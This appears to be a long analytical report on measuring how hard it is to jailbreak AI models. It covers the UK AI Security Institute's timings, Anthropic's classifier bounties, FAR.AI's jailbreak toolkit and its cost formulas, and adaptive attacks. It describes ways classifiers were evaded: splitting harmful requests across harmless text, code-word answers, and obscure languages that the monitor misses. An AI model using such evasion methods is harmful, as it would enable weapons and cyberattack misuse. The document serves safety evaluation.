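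Who pays for the search also matters. Anderson mainly argues that poor security often comes from bad incentives. When American bank customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered far more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

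Anderson saw the same problem in Common Criteria. The company that wants a certificate pays the laboratory that does the evaluation, so it can shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the process satisfactory in none of them. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, but the incentive exists in every case. AI developers have the same incentive when they test their own safeguards or choose who will. A failed search looks the same whether the testers were weak or the safeguard is strong, and the developer benefits in both cases.

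### Why cryptographers can estimate the cost

Schechter modelled the cost-to-break measure on cryptography, where people estimate what an attacker would pay using the cheapest current equipment and the best known methods. Part of this estimate is simple arithmetic. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. With a sound cipher, a wrong guess also gives the attacker no hint about the right key.

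An attacker may have a better method than guessing, so the estimate also needs a hardness assumption. This is an explicit claim that nobody can efficiently solve a certain mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Because the problem is public, anyone can work on it without access to a company's product. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 to people who could break keys of the kind its products used. Even when many experts have failed for decades, their failure gives a lower bound on attack cost only for the methods they tried, but it rules out far more than a week of failed attempts by one team.

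Even these estimates can fall as computers get faster, as happened with the four-letter password, and as mathematicians find better methods. A large enough quantum computer could factor big numbers far more quickly than any known method on an ordinary computer. A product can also have a flaw unrelated to the mathematics, such as storing the key where other users can read it.

Refusal training and classifiers don't rest on a comparable assumption. Nobody has identified a hard mathematical problem that an attacker must solve to jailbreak a chatbot, and attackers can sometimes learn what to try next from the way a model refuses. An estimate of what a jailbreak costs therefore depends almost entirely on who has searched for jailbreaks, how, and for how long.

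### When cost is a valid measure

Taken together, this work suggests that attack cost is a valid measure of security against a particular attacker under five conditions:

- Capable testers have looked for the cheapest way to reach the attacker's goal, using several different methods and considering other systems that would serve the attacker equally well.
- The figure includes the per-use cost and spreads the search cost over everyone who could reuse the discovery.
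- It reflects the skill, tools and access of the attacker in question, including anything that attacker could copy or buy from others.
- Testers have measured it recently enough to take account of new tools and newly published attacks.
- The people who measured it had no reason to prefer a high figure, or outsiders can check their work.

The break-even calculation also assumes that the attacker wants to make a profit. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves won't attempt a theft on which they expect to lose money, but they exclude terrorists, who benefit from damage even if they steal nothing and may feel they have less to lose if caught. Florêncio and Herley's argument has the same limit, because an attacker who wants one particular result doesn't need to make a profit on average across a million attempts. In Common Criteria, motivation is a reason to expect more effort, because a highly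 motivated attacker will probably acquire whatever skill and equipment the attack requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's comparison still works for attackers who aren't seeking profit, because it compares the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources, not with what the attacker hopes to gain.

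## How long do skilled people need to break current safeguards?

The best-known timings come from the UK AI Security Institute and from Anthropic, which pays outsiders to attack its models. The institute reports how long an expert took to succeed, while Anthropic mostly reports the combined hours of many people, nearly all of whom failed. Safeguards of similar strength could therefore be reported as taking 7 hours by the institute and 1,700 hours by Anthropic.

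### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute's 40-fold rise comes from comparing two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the first model, while breaking the second took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks were for biological misuse and worked about equally well.

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions evaluations of over 30 models, but the 40-fold figure uses only two of them. The institute doesn't name the two models or give the number of testers. The figure is also very sensitive to the shorter time. The rise to 7 hours would have been 84-fold if the first expert had needed 5 minutes, and 21-fold if they had needed 20 minutes.

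The two times also cover different work. The 10 minutes don't include inventing the first attack, which somebody had already published, but the 7 hours do include inventing the second. Part of the rise is therefore probably due to developers blocking known attacks, which forces testers to invent new ones. An attacker who obtained the second jailbreak while it still worked might have needed only minutes.

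Another difference between the tests is that the testers probably had better methods by the second one, because the institute's attacks have grown more sophisticated along with the safeguards. With their methods from six months earlier, they might have needed much longer than 7 hours, or failed, so the rise probably understates how much the safeguards improved.

### Differences between subjects and developers

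Seven hours is at the high end of the times the institute has published. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. When the team compared recent models from different developers, one took about 30 minutes and another about 5 hours. A summary of Davies' talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak because the model answered them.

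Developers choose where to put their strongest protection, and a classifier built to detect biology requests will miss requests about other subjects. Some subjects are also easier to guard because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask about them, so developers can block those questions without annoying many honest users.

More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with how well they resisted selected attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies described the trend as positive but small compared with the 40-fold rise. The competition measured success rates rather than hours, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both are consistent with the institute's view that robustness depends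 mostly on how much a developer invests in it.

Greater model capability can even help the attacker. If a model understands an obscure language or a code that its monitoring classifier does not, the attacker can use it to communicate with the model undetected. A developer who releases a smarter model with the old classifier may therefore make the whole system easier to break.

The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and they produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. However, the institute cautions that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether a novice could understand and use the answers.

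### Anthropic's first contests

Anthropic's first large exercise tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from a pool of 800 applicants that included university professors, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and had at least three blocked. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant.

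These people had more help than most attackers would have. Anthropic described the system's design to them. For most of the program, it also told them which of their answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and then let them try once more. An amateur would usually have no way of knowing which answers had reached that level.

Participants sent in 113 reports. Nine of them contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the team required the full detail, no report answered more than five. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants had exploited the grading by rewording the question until it was nearly harmless or by obtaining very long answers that picked up points through volume. The scores probably exaggerate how much dangerous help participants got.

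The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which makes it too strict to use as a product. A more practical version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, went through automated tests but not this contest. A developer can always make jailbreaks harder to find by making the model refuse more requests, so attack hours are hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

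In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Participants together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one of them found a universal jailbreak.

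### A cheaper successor

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses in the first design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text, so the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer with code words, which the output classifier missed because it processed the answer without the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new system evaluates each answer together with the question, in two stages. First, a linear probe scores every exchange. This is a very simple classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, so it needs almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier that needs more compute. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight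 to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

The team tested this system and three others in bounty programs with eight questions and top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

| System | Testers' requests | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Added computation (first design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
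|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the team's own version of the first design refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests, and the drop from that baseline is about a third.

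The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because successes are so rare. If the final system were no stronger than the first design, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 requests. Assuming they find them independently, they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If the final system were only as strong as the two-stage system without a probe, that chance would be about 48%. The final system may well be the strongest of the four, but one vulnerability is too little data to show that.

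Anthropic also changed the rules during the testing program. For the last two systems, it gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria, which should have made success easier. It replaced four of the eight questions and paid less for attacks that answered only some of them. The lower rewards may have discouraged testers from looking for or reporting partial attacks, and most of the high-risk vulnerabilities were partial.

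The bounty also missed universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe. The team discloses in a footnote that experts outside the program found them using substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 requests to that system. This illustrates the problem with lower bounds on attack cost. An automated attack has since broken Anthropic's classifiers too.

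### Figures for newer models

Anthropic published similar totals for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, this time for cybersecurity. According to SC Media, participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. The firm 10a Labs tried for 20 hours and failed to create ransomware with an older Claude model protected by Fable's safeguards.

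These testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, so people like them probably need more than 330 hours on average to find one. If the average were 330 hours, they would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none. This calculation doesn't apply to people with better tools, or to narrow jailbreaks.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have broken the model almost immediately after launch, which Anthropic denied. A technique found by Amazon researchers had prompted the export controls. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That probably makes the technique much less useful, although an attacker who can keep retrying might still get through if the classifier's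 remaining failures are random.

Comparable totals are hard to find for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Developers and outside testers often publish other kinds of evidence. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated attacks on it. The older jailbreaks are static attacks, so blocking them shows that OpenAI has fixed known problems, but it doesn't show how long a person would need to find a new jailbreak.

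SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI between 26 October and 13 November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when its biology classifiers were switched off. Versions with full safeguards refused all such requests from the start, so the classifiers were blocking nearly all of them, and testers with access only to the finished product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

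The UK AI Security Institute plans regular editions of its trends report, which may include newer timings. Its latest work on these models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), measured how well the models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, could break into a network, rather than how long it takes to break the safeguards.

### What an hour of testing measures

Anthropic uses usage logs to estimate how many hours participants spent. For the final classifier system, it divided time into five-minute blocks and counted every block in which a participant contacted the model. This method counts a single message as five minutes and leaves out time spent planning an attack away from the model. In the first contest, the team adjusted its estimates using participants' self-reported hours, and it warns that this may have made the total too high.

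A more serious problem is deciding whose hours to count. One tester found the only high-risk vulnerability in the final system after 30 hours, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An attacker who could hire that tester might expect to pay for about 30 hours, but one who hired people at random from the same group might have to pay for all 1,736. The second figure is 58 times the first, so the choice of whose hours to count makes a bigger difference than the 40-fold rise between the institute's two models.

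Even the larger figure is very uncertain. If testers find vulnerabilities at a constant average rate, one success in 1,736 hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 310 to 69,000 hours per vulnerability. The times for successful attacks also show no clear trend. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system without a probe took 33 hours to find on average, slightly longer than the single one in the final system.

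Total hours can also overstate how thoroughly people have searched. A hundred people working 10 hours each will all start with the same well-known tricks, while one person working 1,000 hours can learn from each failure and build tools, and will probably get much further. The average participant in Anthropic's first contest spent 26 hours, which may not have been enough to get beyond the obvious methods.

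Money affects when people stop working on an attack. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in that contest, or about $20 per estimated hour. Because it paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, participants had little reason to improve an attack after that. Sharma and colleagues concede that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The institute instead stops timing when the expert finds a universal jailbreak that works well. Neither approach gives testers much reason to look for an easier attack once they have one that works.

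Official testers may have far better access than a criminal. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biology. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, which helped them see why an attack failed. OpenAI switched off some protections and enforcement so that the testers could examine one part at a time.

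An outsider without this help would probably need longer than the institute's experts. The institute's times also don't account for the accounts an outsider could lose along the way, or the two years its team had spent learning how to break models. They are a reasonable estimate for a very experienced team with good access, but not for a beginner or a criminal group working from outside.

### The price of seven hours

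Forty times 10 minutes is 6 hours and 40 minutes, less than one working day. The table below prices the main results at an assumed wage of $100 an hour for a skilled security tester.

| Work counted | Time | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's first model, using a known attack | 10 minutes | $17 |
| UK institute's second model, inventing an attack | 7 hours | $700 |
| Anthropic's final system, successful tester only | 30 hours | $3,000 |
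| Anthropic's final system, all testers | 1,736 hours | $173,600 |

A wage of $300 would triple every figure, but the second model would still cost only about $2,100 to break. Many people who could not have invented the attack could afford that. The relative increase in cost is large mainly because the initial cost was so low.

The $700 wage doesn't reflect how hard it is to find someone to do the work. Few people have the institute's experience, and most of them would presumably refuse to help with a biological weapon. An attacker who can't do the work and doesn't know anyone willing to do it may be unable to buy those seven hours at any price. But the attacker wouldn't need to hire anyone if someone shared a jailbreak that still worked.

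## Can the cost of a jailbreak be stated in money or computation?

Hourly rates vary widely between experts. A program can avoid this problem by running the same attacks against several models and recording what each success costs. In July 2026 FAR.AI used this approach to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for one leading model and more than $14,000 for two others. Other researchers measure computation instead of dollars.

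### Cost per success

The simplest measure is a ratio:

cost per success = average budget per request ÷ success rate

Suppose an attacker makes 2 tries per harmful request on an undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests. Each success then takes an average of 2.5 tries. With a defence in place, the attacker makes 8 tries per request and succeeds on 10%, so each success takes an average of 80 tries, 32 times as many as without the defence.

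*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) used this ratio to test a defence that trains a model to consider where a conversation is heading before it answers. Across seven multi-turn attacks on a small Llama model, the defence reduced the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5% and raised the cost per success by a factor of 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack.

The factor of 122 is the product of two changes. Successes with that attack fell from 104 of 120 harmful requests to 2, a 52-fold drop. The average budget per request also rose about 2.3-fold, because an attack that keeps failing uses more of its allowed tries. The success rate alone doesn't reflect this increase. With only 2 successes, the factor is very uncertain, and a third success would have cut it to about 81.

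An attacker who can choose between attacks will also abandon the one that now needs 122 times its earlier budget. The best alternative may be the attack whose budget rose only 3.1-fold, but we can't tell from these figures, because Miah and colleagues measure each attack's budget in its own units, such as messages or rounds of search. Comparing different attacks requires a common unit, such as money or computation.

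### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and built a toolkit that can combine them into more than 100 million different attacks. The toolkit assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. All of these attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers.

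The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and half state a harmful aim openly. Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken more than two million requests, so the team tested in three stages:

1. Each attack faced 8 requests per domain and had to succeed on at least 4.
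2. Attacks that passed faced 24 different requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal.

The first stage rejects few good attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 25% has about an 11% chance.

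Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained, and an answer had to pass all three to count as a successful attack. To check the graders, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers. The graders' verdicts matched theirs on 89.0% of the answers. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The team calculated these rates after rechecking the 84 answers on which people and graders had disagreed. Agreement had been 86% before this step, which could only raise it because the team did not recheck the other answers.

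The missed successes matter most in biology, where the graders overlooked a third of them. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% cut-off. The misses can't be quite that even, because the same graders credited the expert's attacks with ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, an older model. Still, finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11.4% of successes.

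| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated floor) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated floor) |

Each of these jailbreaks is universal in at least one domain, but not necessarily in all of them. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. According to the technical report, however, neither the random nor the expert attacks produced a universal biology jailbreak for that model, and most of the jailbreaks found by random attacks worked in only one domain. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology. In the other four domains, it had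 about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

FAR.AI uses the same tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered attack of these kinds from reliably getting practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that developers have described publicly and already use in their products. Because it leaves out whole classes of attack, failing it is much stronger evidence of weak safeguards than passing it is of strong ones. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make meeting the standard a condition of buying a model.

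All four models now have successors, and FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as developers release them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results, given as the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate in November 2026 was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for biological weapons were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent and cost the same on each model, a chemical success would cost about four times as much on Astra as on Neon. But these are rates for single successes, so they can't be converted into the price of a universal jailbreak.

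### How 63 finds become $58

FAR.AI calculates its headline price by dividing the money spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,650, or $3.65 for each of the 1,000 random attacks. Since 6.3% of the attacks worked, each success cost $3.65 ÷ 0.063, or $58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the total is about $5,000, or $5 per attack. Since 1.8% of those attacks worked, each success cost $5 ÷ 0.018, or $278.

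These are averages, and an unlucky attacker would pay more. For a 95% chance of finding at least one jailbreak, an attacker would need about 47 random attacks on Grok, costing roughly $170, or about 165 on Gemini, costing roughly $830.

The number of finds depends partly on luck. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 50 to 80 finds per 1,000 random attacks for Grok and from 11 to 28 for Gemini. If the totals spent stay the same, the cost per find is between $46 and $74 for Grok and between $177 and $438 for Gemini. The ranges don't overlap, so Grok was almost certainly cheaper to break with this toolkit.

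When no attack succeeds, calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero, so FAR.AI sets a lower bound instead. If 0.3% of attacks worked, 1,000 random ones would all fail only about 5% of the time. So we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 attacks of this kind work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one that works. The average is 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini.

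The attack counts therefore support a gap of at least 21-fold between Grok and the two strongest models. The dollar figures, $58 and $14,200, differ by about 245-fold, and the rest of that gap comes from how the attacks were priced. A floor of $14,200 for some 330 attacks is about $43 per attack, against $3.65 for the Grok figure. Differences between developers' prices can't explain this, because FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 floor for Grok in biology, where it also found no jailbreak. At $5 per attack, the floor would be about $1,700.

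Even a correctly priced floor applies to the average cost, so some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of attacks worked, about one attacker in four would find a jailbreak within their first 100 attempts. The floor also covers only attacks from this toolkit, because a failed search doesn't rule out methods it didn't try.

### Pricing the first find

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and will stop after finding it. They also have to make sure that it works reliably, which takes more requests. Timm and colleagues therefore make a second estimate for an attacker who gives each attack a cheap screening test and then runs a longer test on those that pass:

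cost = c × [K₁ + s × (K₂ − K₁)] × (V ÷ W) × D

Here c is the average price of a request, K₁ is the number of requests in the screening test, s is the share of attacks that pass it, and K₂ is the total number of requests needed to confirm that an attack is universal. V is the number of attacks available, W is the expected number that pass both tests, and D is a correction for near-duplicates.

FAR.AI sets K₁ at 8 and K₂ at 103. With 103 requests, the attacker has at most about a 5% chance of accepting an attack that works 75% of the time, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. This is stricter than FAR.AI's own final stage, which used 72 requests.

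For example, suppose each request costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the screening test, and one in 50 passes both tests. The attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack and tries 50 attacks, so the total is 875 requests, or about $44. If D is 2, the estimate doubles to about $88. With the same D, an attacker who skipped the screening test and sent 103 requests for every attack would pay about $515.

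The correction D is meant to stop ten small variations on one idea from counting as ten separate weaknesses. FAR.AI measures the similarity of two attacks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, after setting aside any that every attack uses. It then calculates an effective number of distinct successes:

N = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² ÷ (sum of wᵤ × wᵥ × rᵤᵥ over all pairs)

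Here w is an attack's chance of passing both tests, and r is the similarity of a pair. The sum includes each attack paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1. If ten equally good attacks have nothing in common, N is 100 ÷ 10 = 10. If they are identical, N is 100 ÷ 100 = 1. If each pair of different attacks has a similarity of 0.5, N is 100 ÷ 55, or about 1.8. D is N without overlap divided by N with overlap, so in the last case it is 5.5.

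It is debatable whether this correction belongs in a price. An attacker who tries attacks in random order will find a working one just as soon whether the 63 that work are all alike or all different. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block many similar attacks with one fix.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
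|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The choice of method changes which domain looks weakest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber is Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per find, but in the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains with any finds.

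Timm and colleagues also varied their assumptions. K₂ ranged from 21 to 441 depending on how strictly the attacker confirms a jailbreak, and the estimated cost rose roughly in proportion. Raising the cut-off for "universal" lowered the estimated cost, even though a more reliable jailbreak ought to cost more, because the formula requires fewer requests to confirm an attack against a higher cut-off. The order of the models stayed the same at every setting, with Grok cheapest to jailbreak, then Gemini, and Claude and GPT above both, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any of the dollar figures.

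### Counting computation

An attack's cost in money also changes whenever a developer changes its prices. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by counting the arithmetic operations an attack needs. Running a model takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and L is the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion operations (1.4 TFLOPs) to process 100 tokens. The count includes the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the answers.

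The team gave each attack up to ten tries per request and drew a risk-compute curve. After each try, the curve shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far, R, against the average computation spent per request, C. Two measures summarize it:

compute to 50% risk = the value of C when R first reaches 50%

average efficiency = area under the curve ÷ the final value of C

Suppose each try uses 10 TFLOPs, and an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests at the first try, 30 more at the second and 10 more at the third. The attacker stops working on a request once it succeeds, so the average computation per request is 10 TFLOPs after one try, 18 after two and 23 after three. Compute to 50% risk is 18 TFLOPs. The area under the curve is 5.55, which gives an average efficiency of 0.24. The published formula for average efficiency gives a proportion, but Ehghaghi and colleagues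 report their results as risk per TFLOP, so their values seem to include a further division by computation.

They tested ten small open-weight models. The table compares three of them on two kinds of attack. The first uses the model's internal calculations to search for an input that jailbreaks it, so the attacker needs the weights. The second applies ready-made templates.

| Model | Search: success in ten tries | Search: compute to 50% risk | Templates: success in ten tries | Templates: compute to 50% risk |
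|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 400 TFLOPs | 94% | 23 TFLOPs |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | Never reached | 86% | 21 TFLOPs |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 189 TFLOPs | 83% | 25 TFLOPs |

The search attack succeeds less often on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL than on Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen3-4B-SafeRL looks slightly safer, but an attacker reaches 50% risk on it with less than half the computation. Much of this difference probably comes from the models' size. Qwen2.5-7B has nearly twice as many parameters, so every try takes nearly twice as much computation, however well the model resists. Size probably also explains much of the difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the search attack needs 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest also has about 15 times as many parameters.

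The comparison between the two Qwen3-4B models is more informative, because they are the same size. After extra safety training, the template attack needed slightly more computation and the search attack needed much less. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used ordinary-language attacks, while the search produces strings unlike anything the model had seen. Later training can also undo earlier gains. In the Tulu3 family, the template attack reached 50% risk at 52 TFLOPs after the first stage of training and at 26 after the last. A single figure for the computation needed to break a model would hide these differences between attacks and training stages.

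More computation doesn't always make attacks more successful. When the team searched for attacks on a very small model and used them on a larger one, the success rate reached 15% of requests and then stopped rising.

Even the expensive attacks cost little money. The search attack took at most about 10 hours on one graphics processor to make up to ten tries at each of 200 requests, or 3 minutes per request. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, each request costs at most about 10 cents. Making the attack 20 times as expensive would raise that to $2. The models attacked were small and had no classifiers around them, so these figures don't carry over to Claude or GPT.

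### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the price of using the models and assume the attacker already has the toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures show only how hard the models are to jailbreak relative to each other. Building the toolkit meant collecting techniques, writing hundreds of test requests and developing graders to tell useful answers from evasive ones. If that took one skilled person a month at $100 an hour, it would cost about $16,000, far more than the $58. Someone who obtained a copy would pay none of this, and FAR.AI estimates that a person could find some of the building blocks online in about fifteen minutes.

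The figures also leave out the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI's first stage sends 40 harmful requests for every attack, so someone who copied the method and needed 16 attacks to get a first success would send Grok about 640 requests on weapons and hacking. For Gemini, the number is about 2,200. If a developer closed an account after every 50 such requests and each new account cost $20, the accounts would cost about $250 for Grok and $900 for Gemini, several times the price of the requests.

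FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were correct. Its graders looked for specific, relevant detail, and the people who checked the graders were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology. A buyer who pays $58 might get a jailbreak that reliably produces instructions that don't work. A single price can't show how useful a jailbreak is or how easy it is to apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading those qualities separately. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale that covers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to deploy.

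Tool-building, detection and wrong answers all make misuse harder than the $58 figure implies, but expertise makes it easier. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. If each attack still cost $3.65 to test on Grok and $5 on Gemini, the expert could find one such attack for about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because successful attacks go through more stages of testing and the expert's time also costs money. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to a particular model, but doing so would probably have produced even more universal attacks.

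Expertise made no difference on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where all 500 expert attacks failed too. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the team deliberately didn't run the hardest possible test. It left out adaptive attacks, which it considers especially effective against the best-defended models, because running them on every model and request would have cost too much. The $14,200 floor therefore doesn't apply to a program that learns from each refusal and changes its next attempt.

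## Does automated search cancel the gains?

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. In two studies published since October 2025, adaptive programs broke defences that had looked nearly unbreakable, in one case for about $330. That sum excludes the months of expert work behind the program. How much of the safety gain remains depends on whether other attackers would have to repeat that work.

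### A precedent in image recognition

Image-recognition software can badly misidentify a picture that someone has altered very slightly. Researchers have published many defences against such pictures, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. The defences had often looked strong because their designers had tested them only against existing attacks.

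Image software also became very easy to attack. In most of computer security, people find the best attacks. With images, a researcher could write code aimed at a particular defence, and a search using little computing power would break that defence far more reliably than any person could.

Researchers tried to repeat this success on language models but got much poorer results. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether that helps, but it can only change a word by replacing it with another, and the effect is hard to predict. One well-known method sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce 20 tokens of text. In 2025, experts working by hand still routinely beat such programs.

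### Twelve defences and 500 people

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter what goes in or out, and some rely on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence that relied on training, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

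Only two of the 12 defences are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat them 98% and 100% of the time. The attacking program could see how likely the model was to produce particular words, which someone typing into a chatbot can't see. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. The results are therefore better evidence about how people test defences than about the safeguards on biology questions.

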